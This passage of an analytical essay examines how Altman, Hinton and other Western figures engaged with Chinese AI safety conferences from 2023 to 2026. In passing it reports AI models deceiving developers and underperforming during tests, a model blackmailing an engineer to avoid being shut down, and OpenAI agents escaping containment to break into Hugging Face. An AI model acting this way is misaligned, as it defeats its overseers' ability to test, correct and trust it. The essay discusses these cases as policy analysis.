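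A less generous explanation is that Altman was positioning OpenAI and told each audience what would help the company. He talked about Chinese talent in Beijing, about beating China with Trump, and about the cost of regulation with senators. His threat to leave Europe, made on the same tour as the Beijing speech, suggests that he preferred rules that were still a long way off. He also had reason to look responsible in September 2026, because three days before the Fortune interview a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A company that helps write the international scale for AI incidents also has some influence over which of its own failures count as serious.

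But flattery does not fully explain these statements, because Altman and his colleagues did not always say what their listeners wanted to hear. Altman told an audience in Washington to try hard to reach an agreement with the Chinese government, and he called for dialogue with China even in his most hostile article. Lehane suggested that China join a global body without knowing whether the White House would accept the idea.

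The third possibility is that he has always wanted to compete with China on products and power and cooperate with it on catastrophic risk. This fits his proposals best. In 2023, 2024 and 2026 he made the IAEA comparison and said that China must be part of any agreement on the worst dangers. But almost anything OpenAI does would fit this position, because any hostile act can count as competition and any friendly one as safety. Competition and cooperation also interfere with each other, since Chinese officials are less likely to trust an American company's safety tests when that company has asked its government to ban Chinese models.

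On balance, Altman's view of what the rules should cover appears fairly consistent, but there was a lot of positioning in how he presented it and whom he wanted in charge. He made almost no commitments in the speech, so he could praise Chinese researchers in June 2023 and warn of Chinese power in July 2024 without breaking his word.

More speeches will not settle whether Altman is sincere, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sincere executive in his position would call for cooperation 90% of the time, and one who was only protecting his company would do so 80% of the time. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should, after hearing the call, put the chance that he is sincere at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Now suppose a sincere executive would make a serious sacrifice for an agreement 40% of the time, and the other only 5% of the time. Starting again from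 equal odds, seeing him make that sacrifice should raise the estimate to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%.

OpenAI could make several such sacrifices. It could hold back a profitable model that had failed a test Chinese laboratories also recognised, or let an international body's inspectors, some of them Chinese, check its training runs. It could also give Chinese safety researchers supervised access to its models, which would partly repair the damage of 2024. Its private lobbying would be informative too. The charge of positioning would look much weaker if OpenAI's staff had argued for safety talks with China in unpublicised meetings. But if they had argued against binding tests while Altman praised such tests on stage, the charge would be hard to reject.

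The incident scale that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 offers a smaller test that doesn't depend on either government. OpenAI could immediately start classifying its own alignment failures on that scale and publishing them, including embarrassing ones, without waiting for any Chinese laboratory to agree to do the same.

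## Hinton's 2025 visit to Shanghai and how it was received

Unlike Altman, Geoffrey Hinton did not run a company whose promises he could keep or break. He retired from Google in 2023 at 75, as he had long planned, and timed his departure so he could speak freely to the New York Times about the risk of AI taking control. He explained this to a Chinese publisher in December 2025, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He could bring only an argument to China, and he has made much the same one everywhere since 2023, so it is fairly easy to see which parts Chinese officials and journalists passed on and which they dropped.

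### Two kinds of intelligence

Hinton gave his first version of this talk for a Chinese audience, "Two Paths to Intelligence", by video on 10 June 2023, closing the BAAI safety forum. One path is the digital computer, which needs a lot of energy and precise manufacturing but can run the same model on many machines, so the model survives if one breaks. Hinton calls such a model "immortal" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the abstract of a lecture he gave that November.

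The other path is closer to the brain. A low-power analog chip computes with the physical quirks of its own components, so whatever it learns works only on that chip and is lost when the chip fails. Hinton had studied this "mortal computation" as a way to run large language models on far less energy. It needs a new way of learning because the standard method, backpropagation, requires an exact model of the computation, which nobody has for such a chip. His substitute, the forward-forward algorithm, shows a network both real and false examples and adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. Synced reports that it had done well on two standard collections of small images.

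His research had also convinced him that artificial networks might soon surpass biological ones. Deception frightened him most. He said that a system that is good at deceiving people doesn't need a body, because it can get people to act for it. For example, someone who wants to invade a building in Washington can stay at home and persuade others that invading it would save democracy. He could not see how to prevent this.

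Hinton offered the small comfort that AI systems did not evolve and so might lack the competitive, aggressive goals of human ancestors. But he knew of no case of a much less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and he left the problem to the young researchers in the audience.

### The Shanghai Consensus

Hinton went to Shanghai in July 2025, although he rarely travels and has a back condition that makes sitting nearly impossible. It was apparently his first visit to China. He first attended the fourth IDAIS meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, from 22 to 25 July. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted the meeting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads.

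The participants discussed AI systems that deceive their developers, and signed a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises their three requests. Developers should have to test advanced models rigorously, try to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines for AI, with an international body to coordinate the standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design.

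The problem that prompted the statement also makes the second request hard to meet. A model that can deceive its developers can also behave well while inspectors are watching. Hinton later told the American comedian Jon Stewart that models already pretend to be less capable when people test them, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. Inspectors would therefore need to look inside a model or test it without its noticing, and neither method is reliable yet.

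The Shanghai signatories described the danger as more urgent than those at earlier meetings had. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* records that the scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 expected systems that match or surpass human intelligence "in the coming decades", although many thought they would arrive imminently. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose founder signed, notes that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The demands were not clearly tougher, since scientists at the Beijing meeting in March 2024 had already wanted to prohibit systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators.

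IDAIS lists 32 signatories, including Hinton, Yao, Russell, Tegmark and Bengio, who took part remotely. Those closest to the Chinese state included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises the government and helps to set standards. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed, as did a co-founder of the Chinese model developer Stepfun. The earlier Beijing statement had stronger backing from Chinese companies, because the chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research both signed it. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting but isn't on the list, though two of his researchers are.

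Huanqiu, the website of the state-linked Global Times, reported openly that the scientists had met to discuss *shikong*, loss of control, and that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control with catastrophic results. It compared the Beijing statement to the spell in *Journey to the West* that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head, because that statement had called for restraints on the industry. The short article left out the verifiable red lines and the international body, the parts that called for specific action by governments.

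After their discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. They had done the same in Beijing the year before, when officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. IDAIS reported no reaction in its account of the Shanghai meetings.

### The meeting with Chen Jining

On 24 July, during the dialogue, Hinton, Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary. According to the fuller readout, quoted by Concordia AI, Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety" and wanted a global framework to steer AI towards a safe and fair future. The guests agreed that AI's opportunities bring challenges and that progress must go together with safety.

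The Shanghai Municipal Government's short English version includes Chen's hope for safe AI and the guests' praise for the city, but omits their remarks about challenges. A foreign reader relying on it would not learn that one of the guests had come to Shanghai because he feared AI might take over.

### The argument of the keynote

Hinton spoke in the main forum on 26 July, reusing the title of his 2023 lecture, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?". He began with the old dispute between researchers who thought intelligence was reasoning with symbols and rules and those who thought it was learning in networks like the brain. He sided with the second group and joked that people might be large language models themselves. The comparison mattered to his question about replacement, because a machine that merely looked up common phrases could not rival people.

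He then explained why digital systems learn faster than people. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a model, each on different data. Each copy calculates changes to its weights, and applying the average of these changes to every copy gives each one some of what the others learned. People can't share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and a student has to rebuild it from them.

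As a rough comparison, suppose a sentence carries 100 bits of information and a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. One exchange between copies of the model then moves 16 trillion bits, as much as 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to say them all. This overstates the models' advantage, because most of those bits carry little new knowledge, but even if only a tiny fraction were useful, the copies would still share knowledge much faster than people can.

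Hinton next discussed what AI agents will try to do, since speed alone doesn't make a system dangerous. An agent acts in the world as well as answering questions, so it needs to set itself subgoals. In the TMTPost interview, he gave the example that anyone who wants to travel to America must first get to an airport. Staying in existence and gaining more control help with almost any task, so an agent could adopt these subgoals even if nobody had asked it to. He mentioned an experiment in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer after receiving information that the engineer might turn it off and emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair.

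The experimenters set up the temptation, so the result is evidence of what a current system can do, not what it usually does. The argument about subgoals also depends on the task. An agent that books a flight only has to keep running for a few minutes, which gives it little reason to seize power. An agent with a goal that lasts for years has a much stronger reason to resist shutdown, unless its developers have made it willing to stop, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

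Hinton said that people who hoped to rely on an off switch would be like three-year-olds trying to set rules for adults. He then compared AI to a tiger cub, an analogy he had already used in an American television interview that April, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025). The owner can train the tiger not to attack or get rid of it, and Hinton thought that getting rid of AI was not an option. He told Stewart that its possible benefits in areas such as healthcare and education are so great that people won't stop developing it.

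The remaining option was training, which he proposed that a network of safety institutes carry out. In December he described how the network might operate. Each institute would have access to its own country's most intelligent system and would test techniques for keeping it benevolent. It would tell the other institutes which techniques had succeeded without revealing how the system itself worked.

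### Can countries share one kind of knowledge and keep the other?

The plan works only if the methods for making AI benevolent are separate from those for making it intelligent. In Shanghai, Hinton said only that they "may be moderately independent", according to China Daily. By December he called them "more or less independent", although he gave no new evidence in the interview.

Some safety methods can be separated fairly easily from the methods that make a model capable. Hinton thinks developers should choose their training data more carefully and leave out things like the diaries of serial killers. A laboratory could publish a list of what it had removed, and whether its model then behaved better, without revealing much about what made the model capable. The model would probably be slightly less capable because it would have less training data. Hinton admits that this wouldn't solve the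 whole problem.

Other safety methods are harder to separate from methods that improve capability. At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented SafeWork-R1, a model it trained with safety-oriented reinforcement learning. The laboratory claims that the model can reason about safety and reflect on its own answers. A model that is good at checking its answers for danger may well be good at checking its mathematics too. If the laboratory shares the full training method, it could help a competitor make its models both safer and more capable.

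The Shanghai Consensus contains a similar difficulty. The scientists wanted systems that are safe by design, but the more safety depends on a system's design, the harder it is to share safety methods without revealing that design. Hinton's plan therefore looks most workable for tests, data filters and incident reports, and least workable for deep changes to how developers build a model, which his own argument probably requires. Governments would also have to judge which kind of method they were looking at, and would presumably keep doubtful ones secret.

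### Zhou Bowen and Long Teng

Later on 26 July Hinton held a public conversation with Zhou Bowen at a session on the frontiers of science. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025), a notice from the local district government, calls the dialogue "thought-provoking" but doesn't report what was discussed. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports a standing ovation for Hinton at a later panel, quite possibly this one, and says he advised young researchers to look for areas where they think everyone else is wrong.

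Zhou was a sympathetic partner. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts him among the Chinese scientists who have spoken most about safety. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. Like Hinton, he thus treats safety and capability as things that laboratories can measure separately, but he wants the same laboratories to advance both together.

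During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Long said that China attached great importance to both the development and the safety of AI. According to the readout, Hinton replied that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control", and that it was a promising area for cooperation among all nations.

This is the closest either official readout came to Hinton's real subject, but it fits the government's position better than his. Li Qiang had told the opening ceremony that people should always control AI. Hinton argued in his keynote that they probably won't be able to, and should therefore try to build systems that don't want control. An official who believes in permanent human control can rely on rules, licences and off switches, but Hinton was saying that the off switch would not work. He may still have used the words in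 the readout, because he had just signed the Shanghai Consensus, which also calls for human control.

Neither readout mentions deception, self-preservation or the off switch. Readouts usually cover only points everyone agrees on, so these two don't show whether Chen or Long accepted, disputed or even heard the main argument.

### What Chinese readers heard

Journalists reported much more of what Hinton said than officials did. Jin and Qian quoted him on survival, control and the tiger, and noted that he had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. China Electronics News, a trade paper, opened its report on the forum with his history of AI. The shortest reports distorted him most. City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025) included his hope for AI that doesn't want to take control, but described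 him as "advocating for the independence of mechanisms from AI's intelligence-enhancing technologies". This turned his cautious guess about two sets of techniques into a demand that few readers could have understood.

Pandaily reports, without giving figures, that Hinton's warnings spread quickly on Chinese social media, and that reporters connected his comparison of AI to a tiger with the idiom *yang hu wei huan* (养虎为患), to raise a tiger and invite trouble. The idiom made the danger familiar but slightly changed the lesson. It usually warns against raising the tiger at all, whereas Hinton had said that people would certainly develop AI and had better learn to train it.

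Among Chinese researchers, Yao supported the visit most warmly. In Yicai's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said that people could enjoy a better life if they handled safety governance well, and that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for it. But Yao had worried about AI's risks for years and ran one of the institutes that hosted the dialogue, so his support is not evidence that the visit changed his views.

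Dong Ting of Tsinghua University was less impressed. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) points out that Hinton has used the same title for nearly every speech since leaving Google, and that scientists and policymakers from many countries "nodded gravely" in response. Dong sees "a profound paradox in AI governance" behind this apparent agreement, because one conference after another has identified the same shared risks. This is a fair criticism of the audience, since officials can nod at a keynote without committing to anything. But the repetition counts in Hinton's favour, because he had already given Americans and Canadians the same warning and so can't have designed it to please his hosts in Shanghai.

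Richard Sutton, another visitor, openly disagreed, telling a different Shanghai conference in September that fear of AI was exaggerated. Chinese researchers may share Hinton's worry without discussing it as Americans do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcaster asked a professor who has published widely on AI safety whether, over lunch, colleagues compare their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did that. The professor also called *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of runaway AI progress, "too political".

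### What the West noticed

Hinton was a minor figure in much of the foreign coverage. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) led with Li Qiang's speech and then turned to the American AI Action Plan. Foreign analysts had also paid more attention to the Chinese leadership than to visiting speakers. A month before the conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it an early "litmus test" of how seriously China's top leaders took the safety of the most advanced AI, and of whether concrete commitments would follow. Concordia AI found that the official summary of Li's speech closely resembled the one from 2024 and offered little new on safety.

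The visit drew more Western attention afterwards, when Hinton began to praise the people he had met. In *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, Chang and Hsiao summarise a Financial Times interview in which he said that many Chinese officials understood AI's existential risks better than Western ones. He cited his invitations to Shanghai as evidence.

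### What Hinton said about China's leaders

Hinton gave his fullest account in the interview with Stewart. He said he had talked to a member of the Politburo, an engineer who spoke good English and had done postdoctoral research at Imperial College London. Hinton didn't name the man, who was almost certainly Chen. According to Hinton, the official understood "really very well" that AI would become more intelligent than people and that someone had to work out how to stop it from taking over. Hinton came away more optimistic about that danger, and said Chinese leaders understood it "in a way American politicians don't".

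If Hinton's memory is accurate, Chen discussed AI takeover seriously in private, while his office published a few lines about balance and cooperation. The readout neither confirms nor contradicts Hinton's account, so he is the only public source for that discussion. He is a credible witness to what Chen told him, but a weaker one on what "they", the leadership, believe. He had met one Politburo member, whose city was hosting the conference and who had good reason to prepare well and be agreeable. Hinton also relies on the fact that many Chinese leaders trained as engineers. That might help them understand the argument, but many engineers, including LeCun, understand it and reject it.

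His praise was narrower than some headlines suggested. His new optimism was about AI takeover and did not extend to people misusing AI. Shortly before he praised the Politburo member, he told Stewart that the world needed strong democratic governments to cooperate on regulation but was moving towards authoritarian ones. The headline of a South China Morning Post interview from 31 August 2025 quotes him calling the technology race between China and the United States "very worrying".

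In December he was blunter, telling the Chinese publisher TMTPost that a government that controls AI can easily suppress political dissent, and that this was true of both China and the United States. TMTPost used the remark as a heading in its English transcript. Critics who complain that foreign guests ignore surveillance therefore have a weaker case against Hinton than against most, although he said this five months after leaving Shanghai. In the same interview he called China a possible "very important partner" for European countries, Singapore and South Korea in preventing AI takeover. He thought the United States might join later, but not while Trump was in power.

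By then Hinton had also changed his advice. A few months earlier, he said, he had begun to think that developers should give AI something like a mother's instincts, because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one. In this analogy, people would be the babies, and the AI could rewrite its code to stop caring about them but wouldn't want to. Hinton expected the heads of big technology companies to dislike this idea, since they imagine themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant. Chinese officials might also dislike it, because they have promised that people will always be in control.

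Hinton's later contact with China seems to have been mainly through interviews, but the scientists he met there continued their dialogues. Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, and the fifth dialogue followed in London. Tsinghua IIIS doesn't mention Hinton in its report on the London declaration. The signatories put cyberattacks ahead of loss of control, which had been the subject of Hinton's visit, and warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would be able to carry out some attacks that previously only states could.

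## Who still comes, and whether the absence of American labs matters

Hinton spoke only for himself in Shanghai in 2025. Two years earlier, the head of OpenAI, the chief AI scientist of Meta, and speakers from Anthropic and DeepMind spoke at the BAAI conference. The common claim that the big American labs have since stopped coming is largely right about WAIC, where they never had much of a presence, but it is harder to establish for BAAI. WIRED reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only big American lab to send staff to speak at WAIC 2025.

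### Who spoke, 2023 to 2026

The table lists prominent Western speakers whom programmes, organisers or the press have named. "Lab staff" means people who worked for a frontier lab at the time. "Unclear" means published accounts are inconclusive.

| Conference | Speaker and position at the time | Group | Form | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Lab staff | Video | Safety forum |
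| BAAI 2023 | Yann LeCun, Meta | Lab staff | Video | Opening day |
| BAAI 2023 | Christopher Olah, Anthropic (in the advance programme) | Lab staff | Unclear | Safety forum |
| BAAI 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | Academic | Video | Safety forum |
| BAAI 2023 | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Academic | Unclear | Safety forum |
| BAAI 2023 | Max Tegmark, MIT | Academic | In person | Opening day |
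| WAIC 2023 | Yann LeCun, Meta | Lab staff | Unclear | Opening |
| WAIC 2023 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Other company | Video | Opening |
| WAIC 2023 | Richard Sutton, University of Alberta | Academic | Unclear | Unclear |
| BAAI 2024 | Aditya Ramesh, OpenAI | Lab staff | Unclear | Opening |
| BAAI 2024 | Saining Xie, New York University | Academic | Unclear | Opening |
| WAIC 2024 | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Academic | Unclear | Side forum |
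| WAIC 2024 | Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | Policy analyst | Unclear | Side forum |
| BAAI 2025 | Yoshua Bengio; Richard Sutton | Academics | Unclear | Opening |
| WAIC 2025 | xAI staff, according to WIRED | Lab staff | Unclear | Unclear |
| WAIC 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell | Academics | In person | Main forum |
| WAIC 2025 | Yoshua Bengio; Gillian Hadfield, Johns Hopkins | Academics | Unclear | Main forum |
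| WAIC 2025 | Eric Schmidt, formerly Google; Craig Mundie and Harry Shum, formerly Microsoft | Former executives | In person | Main forum |
| BAAI 2026 | Whitfield Diffie, cryptographer | Academic | In person | Opening |
| BAAI 2026 | Andrew Barto, University of Massachusetts | Academic | Unclear | Opening |
| WAIC 2026 | Richard Sutton, University of Alberta and Oak Lab | Academic and founder | In person | Main forum |
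| WAIC 2026 | Yoshua Bengio and Gilles Brassard, University of Montreal; Omar Yaghi, Berkeley | Academics | Unclear | Main forum |
| WAIC 2026 | Paul Triolo, Asia Society | Policy analyst | In person | Panel |

OpenAI still had a speaker on BAAI's main stage a year after Altman's address. Ramesh, who led the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL·E, spoke with Xie at the opening in June 2024 about the future of models that handle images and video, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024). Speakers also came from Meta and DeepMind, though Synced doesn't name them. That month, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its models.

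The 2024 WAIC is the worst documented of the eight meetings. Fortune (2024) reported 500 exhibitors and more than 300,000 visitors, and its writer left "disenchanted" by how far the products on show trailed Silicon Valley's. Most other coverage focused on Premier Li Qiang. Bengio and Sheehan appear in the table only because Concordia AI published an account of its own side forum, and other Western speakers may well have gone unrecorded in the rest of the conference.

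### How far the labs have gone

WIRED's report about 2025 fits the other evidence. China Daily's *Who they are* (2025) profiles 16 of that year's guests, none of whom worked at an American frontier lab. The big Western companies with serving executives on the list were Schneider Electric and Siemens, which make industrial equipment. It is less clear whom xAI sent. Concordia AI mentions Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and is an adviser to xAI but not an employee. It names him as a signatory of the Shanghai Consensus, the statement from the scientists' dialogue that week, which doesn't show that xAI sent him.

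Accounts of the main forum at WAIC 2026 and visitors' reports name no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft. This is good evidence that none spoke on the main stage, but weak evidence about the rest of the conference, which had more than 140 forums. The academic meeting on 18 July attracted researchers from the United States, Japan, Singapore and France, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026). An engineer from one of the American labs could have presented a paper there without any journalist noticing.

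Some foreign businesses still attend. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 30 Chinese and international entrepreneurs gave their views on China's AI industry on the opening day.

The evidence about BAAI is more mixed. Beijing Daily names only Bengio and Sutton as foreign speakers in 2025, but its short article covers the opening, not the technical sessions. Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT took part in 2026, but doesn't name the people they sent. So at least one of the big American AI developers still had some presence in Beijing 15 months after the US government restricted exports to BAAI. As far as the record shows, though, senior figures from the labs no longer address the whole conference.

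### Eric Schmidt and Harry Shum

At WAIC in 2025, former executives took that place. Schmidt, who had run Google and by then ran the rocket company Relativity Space, spoke publicly in the main forum with Shum, who had overseen Microsoft's research and AI businesses. Concordia AI reports that both men thought China and the United States needed to cooperate to keep the world stable and AI under human control.

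Schmidt suggested three subjects for cooperation, and each would ask something of the labs:

- **Red lines.** A lab would have to test for forbidden behaviour, such as a model copying itself without permission, and stop if it found any.
- **Exchanges of personnel.** A lab that took part would have to admit researchers from a country whose companies compete with it, or send its own people there.
- **Non-proliferation.** This means keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. It is an awkward subject in China, where many of the best models are free to download, because a developer can't recall a model once people have copies.

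Shum asked for less, namely that the two countries work together on basic research and hold regular talks on specific topics, which would gradually build trust. Universities could start both without waiting for OpenAI or DeepSeek.

Schmidt could not commit Google to any of this. But as a retired executive, he could float an idea in public without first clearing it with lawyers, and no company would have to withdraw it if Beijing or Washington disliked it. He also had unusual access. He and Mundie had written a book about AI with Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state who opened relations with Communist China, and he and Mundie met Shanghai's party secretary two days before the forum. Schmidt's visit evidently did not fill Kissinger's role, since in 2026 Graylin and colleagues reported a recurring complaint in Shanghai that AI diplomacy lacks a figure like Kissinger, with standing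 on both sides.

### A lab's proposal at second hand

A year later, the policy analyst Triolo spoke on a WAIC panel about the prospects for international cooperation. He said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a self-regulatory organisation for the United States, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. Triolo suggested that other countries might accept the concept over time. He also argued for independent organisations to test models, which he considered part of an emerging consensus in America.

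Triolo could explain the proposal but not negotiate over it. Only someone from Google DeepMind could have answered with any authority if a Chinese developer in the room had asked, as one might have, whether Hassabis would accept Chinese members, what the body could do to a company that broke its rules, and whether Google would show the body an unreleased model.

Several of the people Graylin met that week supported, without prompting, an international standard for safety testing modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He called it the most concrete opening for multilateral work he found. Altman had been recommending such an agency since 2023, but there is no sign that anyone from OpenAI was on stage in Shanghai to discuss what its inspectors would be allowed to see.

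### Why the labs stay away

None of the American labs seems to have given a public reason for its absence, so any explanation has to be based on who comes, when and in what form.

Commercial interest explains much of who attends. OpenAI was already missing from WAIC in July 2023, a month after Altman's warm reception in Beijing. Quin's *China’s biggest AI conference kicks off this week* reported that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla would attend, and that Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, was the only American sponsor. These companies had customers or suppliers in China. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT there, so it had little to gain from a Chinese trade fair. Meta is a partial exception, since it sent LeCun although the Chinese government blocks Facebook. But LeCun was also a university professor, and he was promoting open models that Chinese companies could use.

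American politics has probably made attending riskier for American labs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes how much the labs needed Washington's goodwill in the weeks before the 2026 conference. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Three days later he ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The government had also held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A lab in that position would think hard before its chief executive appeared on a programme with Xi Jinping. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because fewer American companies had been sponsoring WAIC since 2019 and OpenAI was also absent under President Biden.

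Legal caution applies mainly to BAAI's conference, because BAAI is on the US Entity List. A company's lawyers may prefer that employees stay away rather than have to judge, in casual conversation, which remarks count as published research. The listing doesn't explain why American labs are absent from WAIC, which is hosted by Chinese ministries and the city of Shanghai.

The labs also have reason to worry about staff carrying laptops and valuable knowledge into China. That is a sensible reason not to travel, but a recorded address would expose no devices or trade secrets, so security doesn't explain why nobody speaks by video, as Altman did from outside China.

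The organisers may also have stopped inviting the labs. This seems unlikely, since BAAI was still advertising Altman's address three years after he gave it, in a press release carried by Barchart (2026). But the organisers name only the people who accept, so outsiders cannot check.

On this evidence, WAIC was never very useful to the labs, and worsening relations between the US and China have since made the drawbacks of even a video address to BAAI seem to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI's change in approach to China is consistent with this explanation.

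### The lunch at Évian and the commission in Geneva

The same companies do attend political meetings elsewhere. When France hosted the G7 summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the French developer Mistral and several start-ups. They joined the national leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented.

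Three weeks later, on 8 July, a new commission on AI held its first meeting in Geneva, with the support of a UN agency. Its members include heads of state, among them Kazakhstan's president, and executives, among them Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and James Manyika of Google. Kazakhstan's president spoke at WAIC in Shanghai nine days after the commission met, but none of these three executives appears in the accounts of the conference.

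The labs will evidently meet with governments, including some that are friendly to Beijing, when France or the UN is the host. They presumably stay away from Shanghai because the host is China. The labs also had more to gain at Évian, because the leaders at that lunch regulate the labs' largest markets and can approve or obstruct their data centres.

But the Évian summit gives little support to the idea that having the right guests produces commitments. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. The G7 already had a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers report on how they manage risks, and ministers had updated it in May. The leaders' final texts didn't mention it, although several of the companies involved in the scheme had attended the talks. Tanner and colleagues record no new promise from any lab.

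### Does it matter?

Critics say that talks between scientists bind nobody. Hinton can recommend that countries share safety methods, but he has none of Google's to share, and Bengio can ask for mandatory testing but has no model to submit. In their view, the conferences have become a place where people without power over AI agree with one another, while the people who have that power meet over lunch in Évian.

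The critics have a good point about information as well as authority. One example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came to light around the time of the 2026 conference. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and Triolo, notes that the defenders turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after an American one refused to help with cyber defence. Engineers in both countries had an interest in learning what had gone wrong. A professor could discuss the published account, but only OpenAI's staff could explain why the containment failed and what they had changed since. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues complained that outsiders can see little of how labs manage risk internally, beyond what the labs choose to publish.

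However, the people from the labs who did come committed their companies to very little. Altman's one checkable promise was about releasing models. Ramesh talked about generating video, and LeCun described a design that nobody had built. Nothing suggests that a chief executive would have promised more to a Chinese audience in 2026, while the US government was watching, though one could have.

The Chinese side has a similar gap. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for testing advanced models, but he found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The lab also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors. If OpenAI had sent someone to Shanghai to negotiate a shared test, it isn't clear who could have agreed to it for the Chinese companies.

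Independent scientists have one clear advantage in that listeners have less reason to suspect their motives. If an OpenAI executive had told WAIC in July 2026 that releasing powerful models for anyone to download was dangerous, many in the audience would have heard a competitor complaining, because Moonshot had just released Kimi K3 that way. Bengio could make the same argument without that difficulty. The advantage is smaller for some of the other guests, such as Sutton, who was raising money for a company when he spoke that week. Safety also stayed on the programme despite the absence of the American labs. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2025, up from 15 the year before, and for the first time one of the conference's main sessions was devoted to the subject.

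Defenders of the arrangement add that the labs now meet Chinese experts in private, and there is some evidence of this. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Shanghai Consensus in 2025, the day before WAIC opened. People from industry also attended that week's closed workshop on AI emergencies, though the organisers didn't identify their companies. Triolo mentions closed-door meetings at the 2026 conference too. But these examples don't show that private contact has replaced public contact. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the confidential Geneva talks in the same year that Altman spoke in public, so the labs were doing both then. Without knowing how many private meetings take place now, outsiders can't tell whether they have increased to replace the speeches or declined along with them.

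Graylin's account suggests that it isn't enough in any case. He concludes that the United States has neither the people in place to carry out a technical arrangement with China nor the political support at home to sustain one. The labs can't supply the political support, but they could help with the people, since a shared vocabulary for incidents or a common set of tests would need engineers who know how models fail.

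The absence of American labs therefore matters little when the aim is to persuade. Hearing Hinton probably helps a student deciding whether to work on alignment more than hearing a vice-president of OpenAI would. The absence matters more when the two sides need to compare how they test models or handle an accident, and increasingly so as Chinese models improve. In 2024 Fortune's writer could leave Shanghai thinking that Silicon Valley was comfortably ahead, but by 2026 an American company under attack was relying on a Chinese model to defend itself.

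A chief executive speaking on the main stage would do little about this. A researcher who runs a lab's safety tests could do more. The researcher could join one of the small forums by video, explain a published test and take questions from people who run similar tests in Shanghai. That would avoid the risk of travel and of being photographed with Xi, though the lab would still have to be willing to defend the appearance in Washington.

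## Whether the speeches changed Chinese thinking and policy

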